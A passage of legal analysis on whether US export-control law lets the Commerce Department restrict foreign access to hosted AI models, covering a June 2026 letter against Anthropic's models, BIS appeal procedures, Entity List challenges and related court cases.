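Even if the bypass was serious, Commerce needed legal authority to act on it. Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the U.S. Code, part of ECRA, permits interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require licences because of military-intelligence uses and users. Under either provision, the department has to show that a model is something it may control and that letting a foreigner use it is an export, reexport or transfer.

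ECRA defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and the EAR use "required" instead of "necessary". The law firm Mayer Brown points out in an analysis on Mondaq that the letter does not name any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 is required. The EAR's definition of technology mentions "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and presumably refers to things like engineering models. The only earlier AI control of this kind, ECCN 4E091, covered weights.

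The government's argument is easiest to make for model weights. They are unpublished, they contain all the information needed to run the model, and copying them abroad is plainly a transmission. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export control law. The *Harvard Law Review* suggests that Anthropic might be able to use the exclusion for published software, since so many people had access to Fable 5. This seems doubtful for the weights, because the exclusion covers things the public can obtain and pass on, and Fable 5's users could not do either with the model itself.

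The citation of section 4817 raises a separate problem. The section allows BIS to impose an interim control by informing a company that it needs a licence, but only for technology that the government has identified as emerging or foundational. ECRA provides an interagency process for identifying such technology, with public notice and comment. According to Kessler, no interagency review preceded the letter. Unless the government had already identified models of this kind, it is doubtful that section 4817 could support the order.

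### Whether an answer is a release

Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract. Anthropic sends an answer across the border but not the weights, so it has not sent the model to Canada in any ordinary sense. If a Canadian on a work visa makes the same request in San Francisco, nothing crosses the border, and Commerce has to rely on the deemed export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code.

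In 2016 BIS explained that a release must reveal the technology. Briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical or potential access to it. The Harvard Law Review applies this standard to Fable 5 and finds that the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. If the user's exchange with the model is not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict it inside the United States.

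The argument is much stronger for some of Anthropic's own staff. An engineer who works directly with the weights may well receive technology, so a licence requirement for foreign engineers would fit the existing rules. It would also be awkward, because the company may need these engineers to repair the safeguards. The argument is also stronger for placing a copy of the weights in a foreign data centre to serve nearby customers. The letter was therefore probably lawful in part, but that part covered only a few employees and server operators and left out nearly everyone who lost access.

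### Whether single answers could be controlled

The government could instead treat each answer as the export. An answer is clearly released, since it reaches the user. If it contains information required to develop a controlled item, such as certain software for breaking into computers, it may be controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition arguably extends this far.

This theory is more convincing for some answers than others. Detailed instructions for building a controlled intrusion tool might qualify, but a contract summary or a cake recipe would not. Even in cybersecurity, the control list exempts information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. Anthropic says the Amazon test involved only routine defensive work.

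The government could therefore conceivably require a licence for dangerous answers, but Lutnick required one for two whole models. To justify the broader requirement on that basis, the government has to argue that Anthropic's filters were so unreliable that only a complete ban would stop the dangerous answers. The legality of the order would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. That argument would also conflict with BIS's position on potential access, because the department would be restricting answers that nobody had yet requested.

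### A worldwide ban based on military intelligence

Section 744.22 is useful to the government because it applies to any item subject to the EAR, so BIS did not need to put the models on the control list first. The section also addresses a real concern, since a foreign intelligence service would want a tool that finds unknown flaws in widely used software. Mondaq accepts that the public record gives BIS some factual basis for this concern.

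But the section concerns military-intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to require a licence for a dentist in Denmark. The best defence of this is that users can hide where they are. A Chinese intelligence officer can register with a Danish address and use a commercial service to disguise his location, so a ban limited to China would not stop him. BIS applied similar reasoning in November 2026, when it extended the chip controls to Malaysia and four other countries because of the risk of diversion.

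The analogy is imperfect because BIS named the five countries in a published rule and gave its reasons, while the June letter covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company knew. The R Street Institute observes that an American could still have asked the questions and forwarded the answers. Section 744.22 refers to "specific" exports, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement for all of them. The section might have supported a ban on users in the named countries and a duty to check suspicious accounts elsewhere. But it applies only to exports, reexports and transfers, so it provides no authority if answering a prompt is none of these.

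### Cloud services and distillation

BIS issued opinions on cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The 2011 opinion covered foreign nationals who administer a cloud provider's computers. According to Mondaq, the three together support a consistent rule that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on the opinions widely, and they were still on BIS's website when the letter was sent.

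BIS could try to distinguish its earlier opinions on rented computing. A customer in 2009 rented a machine and ran its own program on it, so the provider supplied hardware and electricity but no expertise. The provider of a hosted model supplies expertise as well, so an opinion about rented processors should not automatically settle how the rules apply when a model's output includes instructions for attacking a network. But this difference supports the theory that some answers are controlled technology much more than the theory that all access is an export. The letter contained no explanation of how BIS's view had changed.

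The other possible reply is that access may come close to a transfer of the model if a Chinese developer can reproduce much of the model's ability by training on millions of its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic would find this hard to deny after the accusations it made in February 2026.

The *Harvard Law Review* compares a chatbot's answers to object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code with great effort, yet the EAR exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. The *Review* argues by analogy that the possibility of laborious reconstruction should not make a chatbot's answer a release.

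That comparison is persuasive as a reading of the existing rules but less persuasive as policy, because distillation can be cheaper than rebuilding source code and the result may be worth far more. Even then, distillation would justify limits on suspicious bulk use but not a ban on single questions. It also has little to do with the events of June, when officials worried about attackers using Fable 5, not competitors copying it.

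The government could have used sanctions law, which covers services more easily than export controls do. The Treasury Department already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But the main sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. BIS could also have published a temporary entry on the control list, in a category it keeps for items it has not yet classified. An article on Mondaq suggests this for models above some stated technical level. Every developer would then at least have known where the limit was.

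In November 2026, BIS wrote a public rule on remote access that attached the licence requirement to the hardware, according to Jones Day. BIS therefore did not need to claim that using a model over the internet is an export.

### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would add remote access to ECRA as a fourth kind of controlled activity, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could then require licences for remote access and penalise violations. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Its supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. The Senate has a narrower version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

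| | Letter of 12 June 2026 | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Any item under ECRA | Items on the control list |
| Whose access | Every foreign person | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Kind of access | Any | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure, from outside the US |
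| Risk required | Unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use | Use could pose a serious risk | Use has demonstrated a serious risk |
| Duration | Until Commerce withdrew it | No end date | Ten years |

The House bill could have authorized an order like the June one, as long as a hosted model counts as an item under ECRA. The Senate bill almost certainly could not have, because the control list has had no entry for model weights since November 2026, a finished chatbot is not computing infrastructure as the bill uses the term, and the bill would not cover users in Canada or Denmark. The Senate bill would, however, let BIS require a license to rent chips to a Chinese company that trains a model for cyberattacks.

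Opponents of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS currently lacks this power. The inference has some force, because the House would have had little reason to add a fourth activity if the first three already covered remote access. But legislators also pass bills to remove doubt, and one chamber's vote does not change what ECRA means. A press release from Senator McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), states only that ECRA does not "explicitly address" remote access.

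Neither bill would necessarily stop the government from imposing controls by private letter. Both require the Commerce Department to keep Congress informed of planned regulations on remote access, but a letter to one company is arguably not a regulation, so BIS might be able to send the letter before telling Congress.

Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the Senate had still not passed either version in late November 2026. Lawmakers were then trying to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which could in principle include remote-access provisions too. If neither version becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the legislation.

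### Frontier releases since July 2026

No published export rule requires a licence to let ordinary foreign customers use a hosted model. At the July hearing, Kessler named the executive order of 2 June as the current framework for releases. Review under the order is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. The R Street Institute sees the letter to Anthropic as the kind of preclearance that the order disclaimed. The conflict is more political than legal, however, because the order also preserves agencies' statutory powers, and Commerce claimed to be using one.

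A committee member asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if its maker bypasses the order's procedure. A developer can legally decline the review, but it has seen that the government may then restrict its model. The law firm HSF Kramer therefore doubts that the procedure is voluntary in practice.

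Developers have adjusted to these controls. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners approved by the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards a wider release. Anthropic has promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also report significant jailbreaks, share intelligence on misuse before publishing it, and set aside computing power for government testing. It still argues for binding rules that apply equally to every developer. Such an arrangement gives the government much of what a licensing system would, but without published criteria or a formal decision that a company could contest.

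BIS does not appear to have used an is-informed letter against another hosted model since then, but the evidence is thin. The National Law Review's late-July list of unpublished AI restrictions includes the two letters to Anthropic and none to another model developer, and no developer seems to have announced another by early December. A listed company like Nvidia has to tell its investors about a letter that threatens its revenue, but Anthropic was still privately held in June, and the public learned of the first letter because the company chose to announce it. A developer that received a letter before a launch could delay the model and give some other reason.

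## Appeals within the Commerce Department and stays pending appeal

BIS must warn the Californian seller before refusing a licence for the eight H100s. The seller can then argue against the refusal and, if that fails, appeal to the official who heads the bureau. Different procedures apply to foreign companies on the Entity List and to companies that BIS has cut off from American exports in an emergency.

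### The notice of intent to deny

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must send the applicant a written notice within five days of deciding to refuse a license. BIS rules require the notice to cite the statute and regulation behind the refusal, name an official with whom the applicant can discuss it, and mention the right to appeal. The notice must also describe any changes to the application that would lead BIS to reconsider. For the Malaysian sale, one such change might be a promise by the operator not to rent the server to the Shanghai company. BIS can pause the 90-day period while the seller negotiates changes with its foreign customer.

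The notice must also give "the specific considerations" that led to the decision, but only as far as national security and foreign policy allow. If BIS relied on an intelligence report about the operator, it can cite the regulation and leave out the report, so the seller has to contest the decision without knowing the evidence for it.

The seller has 20 days from the date of BIS's notice to respond. The refusal becomes final 45 days after that date, without further notice, unless BIS tells the seller by then that the decision has changed. The seller then has another 45 days to appeal. For a notice dated 1 March, the response is due by 21 March, the refusal becomes final on 15 April, and any appeal is due by 30 May.

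Part 756 of the EAR, which covers appeals, instead requires the appeal to arrive within 45 days of the date on the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) written notice of its action. If the seller receives only the notice of intent to deny, the deadline could be 15 April, the day the refusal becomes final. The later date under Part 750 is almost certainly the intended one, because that part deals specifically with licence refusals. A careful applicant would still ask BIS to confirm the deadline.

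An applicant that is kept waiting receives no notice. The deadline for appeals under Part 756 runs from a written decision, so companies have no obvious way to appeal against delay, even after waiting more than a year. BIS can also return an application without action if it cannot correct a serious deficiency. If the applicant files again, the 90-day period restarts.

### Who can appeal, and against what

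Any person "directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may appeal. Part 756 does not define the phrase, but BIS's *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports to Entities* (2008) gives as examples an applicant whose licence is refused and a company on the Entity List that is a party to the refused application. By the same reasoning, the Malaysian operator could appeal if BIS refused a licence for a server meant for it. The Shanghai company's position is less certain, because it would only rent the server.

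Part 756 excludes four kinds of action:

- Issuing, amending or revoking a regulation.
- Most penalties and most orders that deny a party its export privileges.
- Decisions on requests to leave the Entity List or two similar lists, one of military end users and one of parties that BIS could not verify.
- Decisions on whether exporters may use one particular licence exception for certain military equipment.

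Part 756 does not allow appeals against regulations, and this matters most for chips. The Malaysian operator cannot appeal against the November 2026 rule that put Malaysia on the list of restricted destinations. It can ask BIS at any time to amend the rule, but part 756 sets no deadline for BIS to reply. It can appeal only if BIS applies the rule to it, for example by refusing a licence.

Is-informed letters are not among the exclusions. A letter to one company is an administrative action in the ordinary sense, and it directly affects the recipient. The rules of the End-User Review Committee, which runs the Entity List, also distinguish between informing a party "individually" and amending the EAR. This suggests a letter is not a regulation, so the recipient has a good argument that it can appeal.

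BIS could argue that a letter is not a refusal and that the recipient should first apply for a licence. It used similar reasoning in 2008 to deny companies a separate appeal against their listing. The text of part 756 does not settle whether a recipient can appeal the letter directly.

An appeal of the June 2026 letter to Anthropic would have faced a further difficulty, because Part 756 covers actions "taken by BIS" and Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, signed that letter. To grant the appeal, the under secretary would have had to overrule his own superior. Lutnick withdrew the requirement after 18 days of negotiation, well before 45 days had passed.

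### How the under secretary decides

The appeal goes to the under secretary who heads BIS, currently Jeffrey Kessler. The appellant must file a full written statement and can ask for an informal hearing, which the under secretary may refuse. Hearings normally take place in Washington, and the courts' rules of evidence do not apply. At the hearing, the appellant speaks about the papers it has submitted and any the department has made available. The under secretary can also consider other documents BIS holds and consult anyone, so he may rely on material the appellant has never seen.

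He must decide within "a reasonable time" and give written reasons. His decision is final within the department.

The under secretary may delegate the decision only to another BIS official. An employee from elsewhere in the Commerce Department can preside over the hearing and recommend a result, but the recommendation does not bind the under secretary. Part 756 aptly calls the procedure "reconsideration". If Kessler personally screens every licence application, as NPR's sources claim, the seller would be asking him to reverse a decision he had already approved. An appeal therefore makes most sense for a company that has new evidence or can now offer stricter conditions.

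Under the rules as written, he appears to have wide power to reverse a refusal. No recommendation binds him, so he could apparently grant a licence that the Defense Department had opposed. Part 756 does not specify whether he could also overturn a refusal that reached the cabinet-level review board or the president, but it would be surprising if he could.

### What a stay can and cannot do

An appeal does not suspend the decision. If the appellant requests a stay, the under secretary may grant one after allowing a response, presumably from the BIS office that made the decision. Part 756 sets no criteria for granting a stay and no deadline for ruling on the request.

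A stay would do almost nothing for the Californian seller, because the regulations prohibit the shipment without a licence whether or not BIS's refusal is in force. Suspending the refusal would at most make the application pending again, and the seller would still need the under secretary to approve it before shipping the server.

A stay has a very different effect if BIS interrupts a trade that was already lawful. Suppose BIS had granted the seller a licence for 400 servers, valid for the usual four years, then revoked it after the seller had shipped 100. BIS may revoke a licence without notice, and may even order the return of a shipment already on its way. A stay would put the licence back into force, and the seller could deliver the other 300 servers while the under secretary considered the appeal.

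For the same reason, the under secretary would be reluctant to grant a stay. BIS could win the appeal after all 400 servers had left the country and would then have little chance of getting them back.

A stay would also help the recipient of an is-informed letter, if such letters can be appealed. Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence until the government sent it a letter in April 2025. Suspending that letter would have let Nvidia resume sales immediately, without waiting for a decision on a licence application.

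Administrative stays are least available for restrictions on existing trade, where companies would gain most from them. Most of these restrictions are imposed by regulation, and the under secretary cannot suspend a regulation through an appeal. For example, a regulation gives data centres that already serve Chinese customers until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Entity List entries are also amendments to the regulations.

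The Bureau of Industry and Security can suspend its own rules at its discretion, without a company having to appeal. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the return of the Affiliates Rule, with its 50 per cent ownership test, from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027.

### Asking to leave the Entity List

A listed company can write to the chair of the End-User Review Committee at any time to ask for its entry to be removed or changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the request to be in English and to give a basis for the change. PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Entity List Removal Requests* (2026) reports an official estimate of about 15 hours per request, which presumably covers preparing the paperwork, not waiting for an answer.

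The committee's rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, require a vote within 30 days after the chair first circulates the request, unless the members unanimously agree to postpone the vote. The rules set no deadline for the chair to circulate the request.

Removal takes a unanimous vote, so if Commerce, State and Energy favour it and Defense objects, the request fails. Any of the three can then take the case to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where a vote of three to one is enough to win. The listed company cannot take the case there itself and needs a department willing to do so.

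The reply must state the decision and that it is final. It does not have to give reasons, and the company cannot appeal to the under secretary. If the Affiliates Rule returns, the foreign companies it covers will be able to ask the committee to exclude them from their owner's entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended that right along with the rule's restrictions.

Some removal requests succeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains one removal only by saying that the committee had approved the person's request. In a November 2025 rule, BIS removed several entities after concluding, from a "review of additional information", that they no longer posed a significant risk. BIS publishes removals because they amend the regulations, but it sends refusals only to the companies concerned, so the share of requests that succeed cannot be calculated from published removals.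 Part 756 does not require BIS to publish its decisions on licence appeals either.

### Temporary denial orders

A temporary denial order is an emergency measure that bars a person from some or all dealings in items subject to the EAR. BIS's enforcement staff request it from the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, who is also a BIS official and can issue it without first hearing the other side. The rule, *§ 766.24 Temporary denials* in the eCFR, requires BIS to show that the order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an "imminent" violation, though BIS need not know when the violation will happen. Evidence of earlier violations that were deliberate, covert and likely to recur can be enough. For example, BIS might use such an order against a Singaporean reseller caught sending servers to China under false papers.

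The order lasts up to 180 days, and the assistant secretary can renew it repeatedly, for up to 180 days each time or up to a year if there is a pattern of violations. The reseller can oppose a renewal and insist on a hearing, but the official who issued the order presides over it. BIS can also extend an order to related companies to prevent evasion. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), such a company may contest only whether it is related to the original target and whether the order is justified to prevent evasion.

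The reseller can also appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes between agencies and private parties. It files the appeal at the Coast Guard's docketing centre in Baltimore, which is not part of the Commerce Department. The only ground for appeal is that the evidence does not support the finding that the order is necessary. BIS has seven days to reply, and the judge normally decides from the written submissions.

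The judge has 10 working days from the filing to recommend whether to uphold, change or cancel the order. The under secretary then has five working days to accept, reject or modify the recommendation, and upholds the order if there is "reason to believe" that it is required to prevent an imminent violation. The appeal does not suspend the order, and the rule has no equivalent of the discretionary stay in part 756.

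### Independence, speed and secrecy

| Restriction | Who decides the challenge | Time allowed for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or revocation of a licence | The under secretary, or a BIS official he chooses | A "reasonable time" |
| Entity List entry | The committee that controls the list | A vote within 30 days of circulation, unless members postpone it |
| Temporary denial order | A judge recommends and the under secretary decides | 15 working days |

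Only the appeal against a temporary denial order involves a neutral judge, and the under secretary who heads BIS can reject the judge's recommendation. The judge's role still has some value, because the under secretary has to issue a written order to reject a reasoned recommendation, and BIS publishes that order.

Critics concentrate on the Entity List. In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, a law student's article in the *Administrative Law Review*, Moloney (2025) writes that listings often lack transparency and involve long delays. She would leave the listing power with BIS, but proposes that the committee give listed companies a factual justification and cite the part of ECRA it relies on. She also wants more staff, and a timetable in the regulations that reflects how long removals actually take.

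The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected several similar proposals when it created the removal procedure in 2008. Two commenters wanted companies to have a chance to respond before being listed. BIS replied that companies could present their case after listing, and that a listed company could appeal whenever BIS refused a licence to send it goods. When one commenter asked for a right to appeal refused removals, BIS again pointed to the appeal against licence refusals.

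That answer is weak in practice. An exporter must first be willing to apply for a licence that BIS will probably refuse. If the listed company then wins its appeal, it gets one shipment but stays on the list.

Another commenter, a former government employee who had worked on licence reviews, warned that much of the intelligence was poor or out of date. BIS refused to exclude old intelligence and trusted the committee to judge its reliability. It promised that the committee would review the whole list every year, which might have caught some of the resulting errors. The current rules provide only for "regular" reviews.

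The government has better reasons for acting before it hears the other side, because the risks of stockpiling and of exposing intelligence are the same here as with is-informed letters. Courts have accepted much of this reasoning in the related field of sanctions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Review Bodies* (2022), judges in sanctions cases have held that national security outweighed the need for a prior hearing and for access to classified evidence. But in a foreign investment case, a federal appeals court required the government to disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company respond.

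The need for surprise ends once BIS has published the listing, so it cannot justify a slow answer to a removal request. A removal request raises harder questions than an appeal against a temporary denial order, because the committee may have to investigate a foreign company's conduct over several years, and this could justify a longer deadline. Secrecy is a reason to withhold particular evidence, but BIS's notices of intent to deny must already explain the decision as far as national security permits. The committee could apply the same rule to its replies to listed companies.

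## Challenges in court

If the under secretary rejects its appeal, the Californian seller can sue in federal court. In suits against most federal agencies, companies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge check whether the agency obeyed the law, considered the evidence and explained its decision. An exporter usually cannot use the APA, because ECRA exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from most of it, including its provisions on rulemaking and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821).

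### What the exemption takes away

The exempt functions include writing export rules, deciding licence applications and maintaining the Entity List. A claimant loses several protections that it would have against another agency:

- An agency must normally publish a proposed rule and consider comments before the rule takes effect. The November 2026 rule on remote access took effect on the day BIS published it.
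- A court can normally set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored important evidence.
- A court can normally order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably. This would have helped companies that waited more than a year for a licence.
- A court can normally postpone an agency's action while it considers the case.

Suppose BIS refuses the licence for the eight H100s because it has confused the Malaysian operator with a military supplier that has a similar name. A judge could send the decision back under the APA if BIS had ignored proof of the mistake, but under ECRA the seller has no obvious way to get a court to correct an error of fact.

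Two exceptions in Section 4821 preserve formal hearings before BIS imposes certain civil penalties. The section also leaves the Freedom of Information Act in place, although ECRA separately keeps most licensing information confidential.

Claimants can still sue on two grounds: that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning outside its statutory powers, or that it violated the Constitution. ECRA does not mention constitutional claims, and the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about the CIA, that Congress must be explicit if it wants to bar them.

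### Changji Esquel and the test for exceeding statutory powers

The leading case on ECRA concerns a spinning mill in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the United States has accused the government of subjecting Uyghurs and other minorities to forced labour. In July 2020 the Commerce Department added the mill's owner, Changji Esquel Textile, and ten other Chinese companies to the Entity List, saying that Changji used forced labour. The company denied this and asked unsuccessfully to be removed.

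Changji and its parent sued in 2021 under ECRA, the APA and the Constitution's guarantee of due process. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the listing until the court decided the case, and based this request only on the ultra vires claim. A district court refused. Judge Gregory Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, upheld the refusal for a unanimous panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. He set out three conditions for an ultra vires claim:

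1. The statute bars review only by implication, without saying so expressly.
2. The claimant has no other procedure for getting its statutory argument reviewed.
3. The agency has plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory".

The case depended on the third condition. Under ECRA, Commerce must list foreign parties that threaten national security and foreign policy. The provision cites a paragraph about weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and critical infrastructure, while human rights appear in a different paragraph. Changji argued that Commerce could therefore list companies only for the reasons in the cited paragraph.

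The court answered that ECRA also authorises "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute, unless another law prohibits it. Protecting human rights is a stated purpose of the statute, and no provision forbids Commerce from listing companies for abusing them. Changji's lawyers had conceded at the hearing that Commerce could probably create a separate list for human-rights abusers. The company argued that naming some reasons for listing may imply that others are excluded. Katsas replied that such an implication was too weak to amount to a clear prohibition, especially since courts defer to the executive on foreign policy and national security.

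Changji also argued that Congress would not need a pending bill adding human-rights abuses to the first paragraph if Commerce could already list companies for them. The court answered that the bill might simply settle the dispute, and that it would make such listings compulsory. Opponents of the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models base the same argument on the Remote Access Security Act, so they should expect a similar answer.

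Finally, the company argued that Commerce had broken its own regulation, which requires "specific and articulable facts" for a listing. The court doubted that breaking a regulation can ever make an action ultra vires. Even if it can, ultra vires review does not let a judge examine whether an agency got its facts right.

Finally, Changji argued that the harm it was suffering justified an injunction even if its legal case was weak. The court did not decide whether severe harm can make up for a weaker case. It held that a claimant must at least raise a serious legal question, and that Changji had not done so.

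The panel took its strict standard from a decision that Judge Patricia Millett (2022) had written eleven days earlier. According to vLex's *Fed. Express Corp. v. U.S. Dep't of Commerce*, the delivery company FedEx challenged Commerce's claim that it could be liable for helping customers violate export controls even if it did not know of the violation, and lost. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court also endorsed a narrow view of ultra vires review and repeated the D.C. Circuit's description of such a claim as a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

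Companies accused of forced labour have a better chance in court when they challenge a ban on importing their goods into the United States. The government puts these companies on a separate list under an import statute that lacks ECRA's exemption from the APA, so they can bring APA claims in the Court of International Trade. In *Camel Group Co., Ltd. v. United States of America*, Judge Lisa Wang (2026) sent a determination by the responsible task force back for reconsideration. Success is still far from assured, as the court refused the Chinese printer maker Ninestar a preliminary injunction in an earlier case.

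*Changji* makes several objections to AI export controls much weaker in court than they are on paper. The June letter to Anthropic seems to conflict with BIS's published opinions on cloud computing and its definition of a "release", but those are the agency's own opinions and rules, not statutes. An argument from ECRA's section on emerging technologies is more promising because the statute itself sets conditions for interim controls. The government could still answer that its power to take "any other action" provides whatever authority that section does not.

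The ban on fees for licence applications is a better basis for an ultra vires claim because it is a specific prohibition that a deal for payment might plainly violate. But the companies that agreed to pay have little reason to sue.

### Legion LegalTech and the problem of short orders

Anthropic never challenged the June order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued in Washington on 23 June 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* reports that some of Legion's software developers were Canadians working from Canada. The order covered them directly because they were foreign persons.

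Anthropic was negotiating with the Commerce Department at the time and told reporters it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. It also had reason to be cautious because it was already suing the government over its designation as a supply-chain risk and would need officials' cooperation for later models. Legion had less to lose from a lawsuit and described its loss as "existential". The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion's argument that AI advances too quickly for a company to regain competitive ground lost during a suspension.

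According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded ECRA, the emergency economic powers statute and the APA. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction. Section 4821 was an obstacle to the APA claim from the start. The Harvard Law Review notes that Legion also argued that the models and their answers were "informational materials", which the emergency powers statute protects from regulation. That argument was similarly weak, because Commerce had cited ECRA as its authority.

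Before considering any of these arguments, a court would have asked whether Legion had **standing**, the right to bring the case. A claimant needs a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy. Legion had a clear injury, since its developers had lost a tool they were using. Causation was straightforward for the Canadians and less direct for the American staff, who lost access only because Anthropic shut off everyone. But the Supreme Court accepts an injury that depends on a third party's predictable reaction to government action, and the shutdown was arguably the only way to comply. An order in Legion's favour would probably have helped, because Anthropic wanted to restore the service.

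The case ended before any court considered these questions. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued, and Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims. The government usually has 60 days to answer a complaint, so its answer would not have been due before late August.

If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued that the case was **moot**, meaning that the court no longer had a live dispute to decide. Legion could have relied on two exceptions. One applies when a defendant voluntarily stops what it was doing but might start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and said it would not put him back based on current information. The Supreme Court unanimously let his lawsuit continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't list him again for similar conduct.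 Commerce had not given Legion even this limited assurance.

The other exception covers actions that are too brief to litigate and that the same claimant can reasonably expect to face again. An 18-day order is brief enough. It is harder to show that Commerce would probably restrict another model Legion depends on, although Kessler's July remark to Congress about the "tools at our disposal" would have helped.

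These exceptions allow a lawsuit to continue, but the customer still has to pay its lawyers. Once it has its model back, it gains little from a judgment because ECRA gives it no claim for damages. The government can therefore impose a short order, lift it under pressure and avoid a ruling on whether it was legal, even if that was not its intention.

### Free speech and the encryption cases

Two lawsuits from the 1990s are the main precedents for treating export controls on software as restrictions on speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas, so requiring a licence before publication was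 a prior restraint, the restriction on speech that American courts distrust most. The licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions and allowed no meaningful judicial review.

The full Ninth Circuit then withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case. Before it could do so, the government loosened its encryption rules, and the full court never ruled on the old ones. *Bernstein* is therefore influential but not binding.

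Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In his case, the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, also held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court said the government might be justified in restricting code because of its interest in controlling what code makes computers do. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional, because they had just changed.

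These cases are most useful for challenging controls on published weights. A developer that posts a model's weights online is communicating with anyone who wants to study or build on them, and a licence requirement would stop that communication in advance. However, people do not read a trillion numbers to learn an idea, as a programmer might read Bernstein's code. Defenders of open models can reply that researchers examine and alter weights to find out how a model works, and that a written description would not let them do this. A court could easily accept that weights have some protection and still uphold a narrow control on dangerous ones.

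BIS's procedure would weaken its defense in such a case. The Supreme Court has required that officials who license speech decide quickly and that applicants can get a prompt court ruling. BIS may take 90 days or more, and section 4821, which protects it in other lawsuits by removing the ordinary form of judicial review, would count against it here. The government would answer that it wants to control what a model can do, regardless of the ideas it expresses. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court relaxed some of these procedural requirements for permits that do not depend on the content of speech, though it still expected clear standards and access to a court.

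The free speech argument is weakest for private weights. A company that sends a confidential file to one paying customer is mostly delivering a product, and requiring a licence for that delivery does not prevent public discussion. An engineer who discusses unpublished research with a foreign colleague has a stronger claim than the company.

Hosted access is harder to classify because the user receives text but not the model. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In 2025, early in a case against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to find that they were, but allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. A Canadian on a work visa in San Francisco has First Amendment rights that a Canadian in Toronto generally lacks, although Anthropic, as an American company, could assert its own right to communicate with the person in Toronto.

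Even if answers are speech, national security may justify limits. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. Legion's best free-speech argument would have been that the June order was far broader than that ban, because it covered every foreigner in the world, including people who wanted help with routine tasks such as summarising a contract.

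### Due process and secret evidence

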